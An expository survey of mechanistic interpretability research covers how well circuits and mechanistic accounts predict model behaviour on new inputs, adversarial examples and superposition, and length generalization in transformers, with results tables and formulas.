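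The guarantee covers only which components are in the circuit. It doesn't limit how far the circuit's output may differ from the model's, on new inputs or even on the original ones. A search that always returned the same arbitrary components would be perfectly stable, even if those components reproduced the model's output poorly. Anani and colleagues therefore tested accuracy on new images separately. The table gives results for the classifier ResNet-101, with each kind of circuit at the size where it did best.

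| Test images | Whole model | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, the familiar photographs | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-C, blurred photographs | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV, unusual settings, poses and weather | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because they fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |

Anani and colleagues conclude that certified circuits generalize better and capture the concept more cleanly. That may be so, and their pictures of what the discarded channels respond to support it. For "digital watch", the certified channels responded to watch faces, while many of the discarded ones responded to hands and wrists. (On another type of classifier, a vision transformer, certification made a difference of only about two points.)

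In every row, though, the certified circuit is the worse of the two at predicting what the model will do. Someone who relied on it would expect the classifier to recognize 94 percent of the ImageNet-A photographs, but the classifier recognizes only 7 percent. The scoring explains much of this. The researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class, after setting all channels outside the circuit to zero, including ones that favor competing classes. A circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100 percent on crocodiles. The whole model fails on these photographs partly because of the parts that the circuit omits, so an account meant to predict the failures would have to include those parts.

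### Would broader data close the gap?

Friedman and colleagues expect that fitting the simplified description on a wider range of inputs would help in some cases. For example, clusters fitted to strings nested at most ten levels deep have no center for level 12, and adding deeper strings would supply one. Deeper strings would also help SVD if the model separates the deeper levels along directions that barely matter for shallow strings, as their plots suggest.

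But broader data won't necessarily preserve weak features. SVD can still discard a direction the model needs if the activations vary little along it, even when the sample includes inputs that depend on it. Broader data also can't correct all-or-nothing attention, because its error came from assuming that only the best match matters, not from fitting it to data. Methods that describe activations as combinations of learned features, such as sparse autoencoders, also depend on a sample and on a decision about how much detail to give up.

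Rai and colleagues tried something close to this remedy for circuits. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on addition problems had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task, which is worse than having no circuit at all. A circuit found on the box task scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A circuit of the same size found on an equal mix of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, so it did at least as well on each task as the circuit found on that task alone.

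However, 98 percent of this circuit's connections also appeared in at least one of the two separate circuits, and many appeared in only one. The search had combined two mechanisms into a single circuit. A researcher who saw only the high scores could not tell that there were two, or which of them a third kind of prompt would use. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which connections matter for each, and then looking for a circuit in every group.

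More data also can't correct a score that ranks the wrong circuit higher. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits of equal size that four search methods found for language tasks. In 13 to 24 percent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher standard faithfulness score reproduced fewer of the model's answers on new prompts. Some disagreement is unsurprising, since the score compares whole probability distributions and the test counts only final answers. But ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts inside it, so a circuit can score well because it still works with those altered inputs. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the wrong ranking reversed in 96.

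The deeper problem is that a team can only broaden its data with inputs it already has. A team that adds lira prompts to its sample has already run the model on them, so its improved account can no longer predict the model's behavior on those prompts in advance. It might still do so for yen prompts. To test how much adding the lira prompts helped, the team could fit the account to dollar and lira prompts only, write down what it implies for yen, and then run the model on yen prompts.

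## Can knowing the mechanism reveal which inputs will fool the model?

An *adversarial example* is an input chosen to make a model fail. Attackers usually find one by trying many inputs, or by calculating which small changes raise the model's error the most. Someone who understands the model's mechanism might instead be able to work out where it should fail and write an input that causes the failure. This is a demanding test of that understanding, because the researcher has to predict the failure before running the model.

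### How GPT-2 picks the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave a higher logit to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

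A simple algorithm would solve the task: list the names so far (Mary, John, John), discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that seems to do this in three steps:

1. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads produce the same information by another route.
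2. At the final "to", *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) read this record and change the queries of the heads in the next step, so that these attend less to "John".
3. *Name mover heads* attend mostly to the name that is left, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The S-inhibition heads pass on both the position of the repeated name and the name itself, but the position matters more. When the researchers patched in a signal that pointed to Mary's position but still carried the name John, the gap fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John".

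The full circuit is more complicated than the algorithm. Some heads lower the score of whatever name they attend to. Others are backups for the name mover heads, so the gap shrank by only 5 percent when the researchers ablated all the name movers. The circuit on its own reached 87 percent of the whole model's gap.

### Repeating the other name

If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should struggle when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. As a control, they added the same sentences about John, whose name was already repeated.

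| Prompts | Average logit gap in favor of the right name | Model prefers the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of John (control) | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of Mary | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control shows that an extra sentence does no harm in itself. The errors come from repeating Mary's name, as the account implied.

The prediction was right about the direction of the change, but its size couldn't have been derived from the algorithm. Taken literally, the algorithm discards both names and has nothing left to output, yet the model still preferred "Mary" about 77 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully understand what happens in these cases. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", and no sentence in the original analysis repeated that name. Wang and colleagues add that someone could have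 found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort. That seems right, because repeating the other name is a fairly natural test for a task about repeated names.

### What the original account had missed

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked more closely at prompts on which the algorithm should fail. They wrote 200 prompts that mention Mary twice and 200 that mention her three times. All 400 mention John twice. They compared the whole model with the original circuit, which they isolated by ablating everything outside it.

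| Mentions of Mary | Answer according to the algorithm | Circuit's logit gap | Whole model's logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Mary | 3.12 | 3.48 |
| Two | None, since both names are repeated | 2.72 | 2.12 |
| Three | John, if the most repeated name is discarded | 3.17 | 1.23 |

With two mentions, the model's gap corresponds to a probability of about 89 percent for "Mary" if we count only the two names. This drop is smaller than the one Wang and colleagues measured, perhaps because the two teams wrote different sentences. The model therefore did better than the algorithm predicted. It did worse than the circuit predicted, and on the prompts with three mentions the circuit's gap was more than twice the model's.

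The circuit did so well because of how researchers test circuits. In the original sentences only John's name was repeated, so only the connections from the second "John" to the duplicate token heads affected the answer. The search had dropped the matching connections from "Mary", and the test replaced their signals with averages. The heads could then signal only that "John" was repeated, and the circuit suppressed that name every time. Nainani and colleagues call this *S2 hacking* (S2 is the second mention of the subject) and stress that the full model doesn't work this way.

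In the whole model, both repeated names reach the duplicate token heads. One S-inhibition head then attends about equally to both names, but two others still attend mostly to "John", which may be why the model usually gets the answer right. Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads. The original circuit had 110 connections, and each extra mention of Mary added 10. With these connections restored, the circuit's gap fell to 1.62 for two mentions and 0.97 for three, somewhat below the whole model's gap.

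They also found that word order has an effect the algorithm doesn't predict. One head in layer 2 attends mainly to whichever name came first, and the model does better when the first name is Mary. How the model chooses between two repeated names is still only partly explained.

The heads carried over to the new prompts, but the list of connections didn't. Wang and colleagues had some evidence that the heads would carry over, because the duplicate token heads also attended to earlier copies of a token in sequences of random tokens. Someone who relied on that general description could have predicted that a second "Mary" would trigger these heads too and weaken the model's preference, but someone who ran the circuit would have predicted a much smaller change. The missing connections resemble dormant components, except that they had been idle only on the researchers' templates. GPT-2's training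 text must have contained many passages that repeat two people's names, so the new prompts were probably within the model's training distribution, even though the researchers hadn't used such prompts to find the circuit.

### Searching for disagreement

Researchers can also look for an account's weak points without reasoning about the mechanism. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the prompts on which a circuit and its model disagree most. It tested the indirect-object circuit and two others. The greater-than circuit completes sentences like "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The docstring circuit, from a small four-layer model, predicts which parameter a Python function's documentation should describe next.

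For each task, they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 *patch inputs*, which supplied the activations for everything outside the circuit. This gave a million pairs. They scored each pair by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(t) · log(p(t) / q(t))

where p(t) is the probability the model gives to token t, q(t) is the probability the circuit gives it, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is 0 if the two agree exactly. If the model is certain of a token and D is 5, the circuit gives that token a probability below 1 percent.

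Earlier tests of these circuits paired each prompt with a similar patch input, such as one with different names but the same place and object. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also allowed any combination of prompt and patch input. They argue that this is fair because, according to the published account of the indirect-object circuit, the place and the object play no role.

| Circuit | Matched pairs: average | Matched pairs: worst | Any pair: average | Any pair: worst |
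|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

Even with matched pairs, the largest gap between the indirect-object circuit's output and the model's was about 15 times the average, and the prompts that caused such failures looked harmless. One prompt described Alicia and Steven having fun at the hospital and ended with "Steven gave a kiss to". The model completed it with "Alicia", while the circuit completed it with "Steven".

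uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit lie dormant in most contexts and become active around romantic objects. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The templates had only eight objects, and four of the ten worst prompts in the unmatched test, including the very worst, were about a basketball. The patch input can also cause the trouble. Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs shared one patch input, and the circuit tended to copy a parameter called "file" from it.

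The greater-than circuit held up best, and its worst cases make sense. Only five two-digit endings, 95 to 99, give a year later than 1694 in the same century, but the years in the patch inputs ended in 01, which allows almost any ending. Activations from these inputs spread the circuit's probabilities across too many endings. The circuit's top answer still matched the model's in all ten worst cases.

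The circuit fails on these prompts, but the model usually answers them correctly. The search therefore shows where a forecast based on the circuit would go wrong, not which inputs will make the model fail. That is useful to know before relying on one, but the search requires running the model on every prompt, so it can't replace a forecast.

### An illusion for a language model

A more recent study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), made a successful prediction about a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It investigated how the model predicts line breaks. Many documents wrap their text at a fixed width, so a model that predicts such text must also predict where each line ends. This is difficult because the model receives tokens with no indication of how many characters each one has.

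In their main example, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current one already has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which won't fit. The model works this out roughly as follows:

1. Heads in the first two layers estimate the number of characters since the last line break. They start from the number of tokens and correct for unusually long or short ones.
2. The model represents this count as a point on a curve that twists through about six dimensions. It represents the width of earlier lines on a similar curve.
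3. *Boundary heads* rotate one curve relative to the other, so that a head attends strongly to the previous line break when the count is slightly below the line width. Several heads do this at different distances from the edge, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left.
4. Later layers compare the space left with the length of the likely next word, and predict a line break if the word is too long.

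Gurnee and colleagues confirmed parts of this by intervening. For instance, when they replaced the activations for 42 characters with the average activations for other counts, the model's tendency to break the line changed accordingly.

They then tried to design a "visual illusion", by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is. First they checked what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attended instead to the string @@. This string appears in *git diffs*, a format programmers use to show changes to a file, where it can make sense to start counting from somewhere other than the line break. The researchers then inserted @@ into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads now attended to @@ as well as to the line break, and the model no longer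 predicted the correct line break, to which it had originally given a probability of 0.79.

To find out whether any odd string would do this, Gurnee and colleagues inserted 180 different pairs of characters at the same places. Most pairs lowered the probability of a line break moderately, but it usually remained the top prediction. A few disrupted the prediction badly, and most of these were related to code or separators. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads also tended to disrupt the prediction more, which supports the explanation. The illusion also worked when they asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was shorter.

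This is stronger evidence than the repeated names, because the predicted cause was specific and not obvious. But the researchers used the account of line breaking in ordinary prose only to choose which heads to watch. They found @@ by watching those heads on a wider range of text. They could also have found it by testing all 9,025 pairs of the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard, but that wouldn't have explained why the string works.

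In simpler models, researchers can sometimes use the circuit alone to predict which inputs will fool the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero, which makes the remaining connections much easier to trace. One model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. Its circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and outputs two brackets when the average is high. An unmatched opening bracket earlier in the text also raises the average, so Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that adding one could fool the model.

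### Does superposition explain adversarial examples?

The attacks described so far each exploit a particular mechanism. But adversarial examples occur in nearly all neural networks, and the best-known kind are images with changes too small for a person to notice. Some researchers suspect that adversarial examples have a general cause, which is the way networks store features.

A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions that are all perpendicular to each other. A network can still represent 100 features in it by letting their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call *superposition*. The price is interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, a later layer that reads off feature j gets

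aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. Suppose the direction for "wheel" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others. One of those features at strength 0.2 adds only 0.02 to the reading for "wheel". Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so the network can learn to ignore such small amounts. But an attacker who raises all 50 features to 0.2 adds 1 to the reading, without a wheel anywhere in the picture.

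This would explain how an account can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail under attack. An account that treats the features as separate ignores overlaps between them. This causes only small errors in training, but an attacker makes those errors add up.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that vulnerability to adversarial attack in very small networks rises with the number of features per dimension, but left open how much this matters in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) treat it as a serious possibility that superposition is the main cause of this vulnerability. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition and generally made the networks easier to attack. Training the networks on adversarial examples reduced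 superposition.

The evidence from real models is weaker. Gorton and Lewis could not change or directly measure the amount of superposition in ResNet18, an image classifier. As a proxy, they measured how well a sparse autoencoder could rebuild the classifier's activations from a small number of learned features. The autoencoder did better on versions of ResNet18 trained to resist attacks, which suggests that those versions have less superposition. Adversarial images also activated up to 2.8 times as many of these features as clean images did. That figure comes from the last stage of the network under a strong attack with many steps, and a simpler one-step attack made almost no difference there. Gorton and Lewis accept that they can't say how much of the vulnerability of real models is due to superposition.

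An older explanation is that classifiers rely on *non-robust features*, patterns that help predict the right answer on normal images but that a small change can destroy. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect the two ideas. He gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. After training on adversarial examples, it had dropped exactly the 70 weak features, which left fewer features to pack into the same space. The setup made this result likely, because the weak features never exceeded 0.2 and the attacks were large enough to swamp them, so keeping them would have helped little.

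Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used superposition to predict what the attacks themselves would look like. In small linear networks that had to squeeze several classes into fewer dimensions, the most efficient change to the input for turning class j into class k is proportional to

Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

where W is the matrix that compresses the input, and wₖ and wⱼ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. Attacks found by an ordinary search pointed almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0. This is less impressive than it looks. In a linear network the formula is simply the gradient of the gap between the two classes, and the search works by following gradients.

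Their other experiments are more informative. When the network had a dimension for every class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Attacks transferred between separately trained networks in 98 percent of cases when the training data forced their features into similar arrangements, but in only 5 percent when the arrangements were free to differ.

Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers trained on photographs. They used only the weights of the final layer to predict how an attack that turns one class into another would affect the scores of all the other classes. An attack that makes a truck look like a car, for example, might also raise the score for "ship" and lower the one for "horse". When the model represented ten classes in two dimensions, the predicted and actual patterns had a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, which accounts for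 less than 3 percent of the variation. The two-dimensional model was also much less accurate, at 59 percent compared with 89 percent for the ten-dimensional one.

Superposition is therefore enough to make a network vulnerable, and in tightly compressed networks it also predicts what attacks will look like. Stevinson and colleagues say that networks can be vulnerable without it, and that other weaknesses may matter more in networks with spare capacity. For an ordinary classifier, superposition is a reason to expect adversarial examples, but it doesn't help much in predicting which images they will be.

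### Finding failures and ruling them out

One failing input proves that a model can fail, so a researcher can find one even if only part of their account is right. Wang and colleagues didn't study the MLPs in any depth and couldn't fully explain how the S-inhibition heads choose where to attend, but their attack still worked. To claim that GPT-2 will never prefer the wrong name on some class of prompts, they would have to know that nothing they left out could matter there. Their own checks give reason to doubt this. They searched for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the whole model differently, and found sets for which the circuit's gap and the model's gap differed by as much as 3.09, or 87 percent of the original gap.

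Testing more prompts helps, but it can still miss the worst cases. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,736 random samples are enough to put an upper limit, with 99 percent confidence, on the divergence for all but the worst 1 percent of prompts. That limit applies only to prompts drawn from the same templates.

Ruling out failures takes a statement about every input in some region. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines a circuit C of a network N as robust over a region Z if

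‖C(z) − N(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

where δ is the largest error allowed. The region can be, for instance, all images that differ from a given photograph by no more than a small amount per pixel. That is an infinite set, so no amount of sampling could cover it, and the method has to prove the inequality instead. Anyone who can work out what the circuit does throughout the region then also knows what the model does, to within δ. The proof doesn't extend to a photograph of the same object in different weather, which lies far outside the region.

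Even within such a region, ruling out attacks doesn't require a mechanistic account. Anani and colleagues adapted their method for circuits from an older one that requires no knowledge of how a classifier works. The older method collects the classifier's answers to many randomly altered copies of an input. If enough of the answers agree, it guarantees that no change below a certain size will alter the majority answer. For larger changes, such as an extra sentence or a stray @@, a mechanistic account can suggest what to try, but testing 180 strings, as Gurnee and colleagues did, doesn't guarantee how the model will respond to a longer one.

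## Can the mechanism tell us whether a model will handle longer inputs?

A model shows *length generalization* if it performs correctly on inputs longer than those in training. Longer inputs should be a favorable case for mechanistic prediction because the task's rule and the model's weights stay the same. Someone who knows how an attention head divides its attention among 16 tokens should be able to work out what it does with 1,000.

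### Attention that thins out

A head converts its scores for the positions it can read from into weights that add up to 1. It does this with the *softmax* function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose the right position scores Δ higher than each of the n − 1 others, which all have the same score. Its weight is then

e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1)

With Δ = 5, e^Δ is about 148, and the weight falls as the input grows:

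| Number of positions n | Weight on the right position |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 |

To keep a weight of 0.91 at n = 1,000, the head would need a lead of about 9.2, and each further tenfold increase in length would require another 2.3. If the scores stay about the same on longer inputs, anyone who has measured them on short inputs can make this forecast before running a long one.

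Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved a general version in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. If a head's highest and lowest scores differ by δ, no position in an input of length n can get a weight above e^δ / n. A transformer with a finite vocabulary can only produce scores within a fixed range, so the largest weight any head can give one position shrinks toward zero as the input gets longer. They also trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest of up to 16 items. Its accuracy was 98.6 percent with 16 items, 89.7 percent with 128, 53.8 percent with 1,024 and 12.4 percent with 16,384.

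We can't tell from the theorem alone how soon this happens in a given model. In Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, the heads had an average spread δ of 5.7 on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. At the end of that file, a head with the average spread can't give any token more than about 7 percent of its attention. But the largest spread was 14.8, and for a head with that spread, the bound doesn't limit attention until the input reaches 2.6 million tokens. Researchers therefore have to do the calculation for each head. They also have to know how much thinning the later layers can tolerate, since a head can give the right token a small weight and still pass on a usable signal.

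One remedy is to divide all the scores by a number called the *temperature*, because a low temperature makes attention sharper. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) found that a temperature tuned for tables of 8 cards failed on tables of 48 or more. A temperature that fell as the logarithm of the number of competing pairs rose worked at every size up to 364 cards, as we would expect from the formula.

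However, sharper attention helps only if the right item has the highest score. When Veličković and colleagues adjusted the temperature in their trained model, accuracy with 1,024 items rose only from 53.8 to 57.7 percent. *Attention at Absolute Zero* describes a second problem in the same task. The scores depend slightly on an item's class as well as its priority. With 16 items, priorities are far enough apart that this does not matter, so training never corrects it. With thousands of items, the effect of class is larger than the gaps between neighboring priorities, so the network ranks the items wrongly.

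### Positions that training never reached

Many transformers learn a separate vector, called an *absolute position embedding*, for each position in the input. If no training input has more than 16 tokens, the vector for position 17 keeps its random starting value. Anyone who knows the training lengths can identify this dormant component without studying the network.

*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) trained two-layer transformers on inputs of up to 16 tokens. At each position, the model had to output the token from three positions earlier. With learned absolute positions, accuracy on 48-token inputs was 37 percent. The model stayed accurate at the 16 positions it had seen, and 37 percent is roughly what it would score overall if it guessed at the other 32. With rotary embeddings, which make attention depend on the distance between two tokens, accuracy stayed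 at 100 percent.

Rotary embeddings don't help with every task. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) tested 25 combinations of task and position encoding at three times the training length, and four worked. Rotary embeddings succeeded when the head had to look back a fixed distance but failed when the distance grew with the input, as it does when a model copies or reverses a whole string. Learned absolute positions succeeded when the answer was always the first token, whose position occurs in every training input. A score derived from the theory used both what the head had to find and how the model represented positions. It separated the four successes from the 21 failures perfectly, though four is a small number and these models had only one head.

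Training can also cover the later positions without long examples. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, packed several short examples into one long input and shifted them by random amounts, as developers of language models commonly do. This way, training adjusts every position vector, so any remaining failure must have a cause other than untrained positions.

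### Two ways to sort sixteen numbers

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained transformers without position embeddings to sort 16 different numbers, usually drawn at random from 1 to 256. The transformers had two layers, with one attention head per layer. The model writes the numbers in increasing order, so at each step it must find the smallest input number larger than the one it just wrote. One attention layer is enough for this, so the task doesn't require the second.

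All the models were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. All those in the main comparison learned to sort 16 numbers perfectly. The researchers ablated the second attention layer to find out which models used it. Some models, which they call *single-stage*, still sorted every list correctly. In the others, the *two-stage* models, the share of correctly sorted lists fell to about zero. Almost no model scored in between.

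The researchers then tested the intact models on lists of up to 256 numbers. Two-stage models were almost perfect at every length, while single-stage models failed on long lists. So models that behaved identically on the training distribution behaved differently outside it, and the researchers could distinguish them with an ablation on short lists.

The explanation has to do with the gaps between neighboring numbers. Longer lists drawn from the same range are more crowded:

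| Numbers in the list | Average gap | Share of gaps equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% |

In a single-stage model, attention goes mostly to the right number but also to others slightly above it. With 16 numbers in the list, an average of 3.6 get a weight above 0.04. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the MLPs then pick the right number from this blend, which is presumably easier when the candidates are far apart. At eight times the training length, the first attention layer gives a weight above 0.04 to 8.7 numbers in single-stage models, compared with 3.1 in two-stage models.

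If crowding rather than length is the problem, single-stage models should also fail on short lists that are crowded. They do fail on lists of 16 consecutive numbers, such as 101 to 116 in shuffled order. The models had almost certainly never seen such a list, because the chance of drawing one at random is about 1 in 4 × 10²² and training used only about 250 million lists. In a further test, models trained on 32 numbers received a list of 32 consecutive ones. Single-stage models picked the next number correctly 89 percent of the time, making about three mistakes per list, while two-stage models made no mistakes.

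Two-stage models cope better because their first attention layer mainly handles small gaps between one number and the next, while the second handles larger ones. Even without the second layer, most two-stage models still chose correctly when the next number was exactly one higher. The researchers also forced one layer at a time to attend to a wrong number and checked whether the model then output that number. Interfering with the first layer's direct effect on the output often produced the wrong number at a gap of 1 but almost never at a gap of 20. Interfering with the second layer nearly always did so at larger gaps.

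At intermediate gaps, the first layer also seems to give the second a rough upper limit. If the model has just written 250 and the first layer attends to 270, the second layer mostly searches between 250 and 270 rather than through the whole list. When the researchers made the first layer attend to higher numbers, the number the second layer attended to most also rose, usually staying below the limit and leveling off near 300. With average gaps, the second layer attended most to the right number about 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the first.

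### Simpler does not always mean better

Neither simpler nor more complicated mechanisms consistently did better on longer lists in these experiments, despite the common view in machine learning that simple solutions generalize better. Among the sorting models, the ones that used an extra layer did better. Gatmiry and colleagues also trained the same kind of model to find the *smallest* of 16 numbers, drawn from 1 to 4,096 with repeats allowed. They again found single-stage and two-stage models, but here the single-stage models did better on longer lists.

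The two-stage models had trouble when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists. Single-stage models had more trouble with repeated numbers. Repeats may be difficult because of the softmax formula. If the second-smallest number occurs n times, the smallest needs a score lead of more than ln n to get more weight than all the copies together. In another task, making change by always taking the largest coin that fits, models that relied more on the second layer tended to do better, but the pattern was less clear.

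So the number of stages doesn't by itself predict length generalization. A forecaster needs to know which inputs make a mechanism fail and how common those inputs are at the new length. In the sorting task, identifying those inputs requires either understanding the mechanism or making a good guess about what to test. Calculating how common they are takes only simple arithmetic and doesn't require the model.

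### What did the researchers predict?

Gatmiry and colleagues ran two-stage models on long lists, found that they generalize, and then proposed the role of gaps to explain this result. That explanation later passed some new tests. If gaps matter, training on longer lists should make models better at small gaps and worse at large ones, and this happened when the researchers varied the training length. Single-stage models trained on lists of 64 numbers could sort consecutive numbers perfectly, but the largest gap that models could handle shrank as the training lists grew.

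The researchers also correctly predicted that wider models would be less likely to use the second layer. The share of two-stage models fell from 100 percent with 32 dimensions to zero with 80. This prediction was about which mechanism training produces, not what a given mechanism does with new inputs.

Now that the link is known, the ablation can be used to predict whether new models of the same kind will generalize. The prediction also held when the researchers steered training by changing the starting weights. In one setup, 26 percent of models were two-stage when both layers started with weights of the same typical size. Starting the second layer with weights 30 percent larger raised this to 100 percent, and starting the first layer with weights 20 percent larger lowered it to zero. The two-stage models still generalized and the single-stage ones did not, although a few of the steered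 two-stage models did somewhat worse than usual.

But the forecast fails when the architecture changes slightly. With two heads per layer, single-stage models also generalize, so the rule "single-stage models fail on long lists" would have been wrong every time. Four-layer models that needed more than one attention layer generalized, but the researchers could not find the same clean division of labor between layers.

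Some two-stage models trained on lists of only four numbers generalized much better than others. The researchers measured the first layer's attention to the input when the next number was one higher. That attention, measured on four-number lists, had a correlation of 0.77 with accuracy on lists of 256, so it accounts for about 59 percent of the variation in accuracy. They found the correlation only after running the long lists, so it still needs to be tested on new models.

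### Which algorithms should generalize?

Other researchers have tried to predict length generalization from the task instead of from a trained model. Zhou and colleagues started from RASP, a programming language for describing what transformers can compute. They defined a restricted version, *RASP-L*, which has no loops and allows only simple operations on positions, such as moving to the next one. Each line of a RASP-L program corresponds to at most one transformer layer. They conjectured that a transformer will probably generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length, and if the training data rule out any shorter program that would fail on longer inputs.

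The experimental results fitted the conjecture. Models generalized on counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol and copying strings without repeated symbols. They failed on addition, on copying strings with repeats, and on parity, which means deciding whether the number of 1s is odd. The conjecture also suggested a way to make addition easier. Ordinarily, the first digit of the answer can depend on carries from all the later ones. Writing the answer in reverse order, with markers showing which digits belong together, makes a short program possible. Most models trained on more than 40 digits in this format could add 50-digit numbers.

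Zhou and colleagues call the conjecture phenomenological rather than mechanistic because they don't claim that a model's weights contain the program. The conjecture is a theory about tasks, so it can't distinguish between two models that learned the same task in different ways. For example, sorting has a one-line RASP-L program, yet whether Gatmiry and colleagues' models could sort longer lists depended on the random starting weights.

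Xinting Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that studied PriceTag, turned the idea into a theorem in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They used *C-RASP*, a language whose programs count the positions that meet some condition and compare the counts. For example, a program checks whether a string contains "ab" by counting the places where a b directly follows an a and testing whether the count is at least 1.

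The theorem is about an idealized learner. For each length n, the learner chooses from all transformers that give the right output on every input up to length n/2. It picks one that is nearly as simple as possible, by a measure that includes the number of layers, the precision and the size of the weights. If a C-RASP program solves the task, then from some n onward the chosen transformer is right on every input up to length n. This happens because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some length. Once the training inputs are long enough, only correct algorithms remain.

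Xinting Huang and colleagues tested this on 17 simple formal languages. They found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that none exists for the other four. After training on strings of up to 50 symbols, transformers with learned positions generalized to lengths of 101 to 150 on the 13 languages and failed on the other four. The prediction was right for all 17 languages and didn't require looking at the models' weights. However, the researchers tried different training settings until one did well on strings of up to 100 symbols. Their success therefore shows that training can produce a model that generalizes, but not that every model with perfect training accuracy will.

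Ordinary language models meet some of the theorem's assumptions but not others:

| Assumption | Ordinary language models |
|---|---|
| A finite vocabulary, and attention only to the current and earlier positions | Met |
| Limited precision in the attention scores | Met |
| Correct output on every input up to half the maximum length | Not met, since training covers only a sample and leaves some errors |
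| A learner that chooses nearly the simplest transformer that fits | Training may favor simplicity, but not by this exact measure |
| Learned absolute positions or none | Often not met, since many models use rotary embeddings |
| Attention scores multiplied by the logarithm of the input length | Not part of standard attention |

The last assumption matters because it removes the thinning of attention. With this factor, the weight on the right position becomes n^Δ / (n^Δ + n − 1), which approaches 1 as n grows whenever Δ is greater than 1. For Δ = 2, it is 0.94 at n = 16 and 0.999 at n = 1,000. Standard attention lacks this factor, so a model that uses it could fail on a task where the theorem guarantees success. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as the standard formalism for this kind of question, but notes that its guarantees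 rest on an idealized learning model.

### How long must the training inputs be?

The theorem guarantees that some training length is sufficient but doesn't specify which one. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gave the first numerical bounds. For one-layer models with limited precision, the bound grows with, among other things, the size of the weights and the sixth power of the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of only 100 tokens, the sixth power alone is 10¹². Such bounds are far too large to use as training lengths, and Izzo and colleagues treat them as a guide to which tasks need longer inputs.

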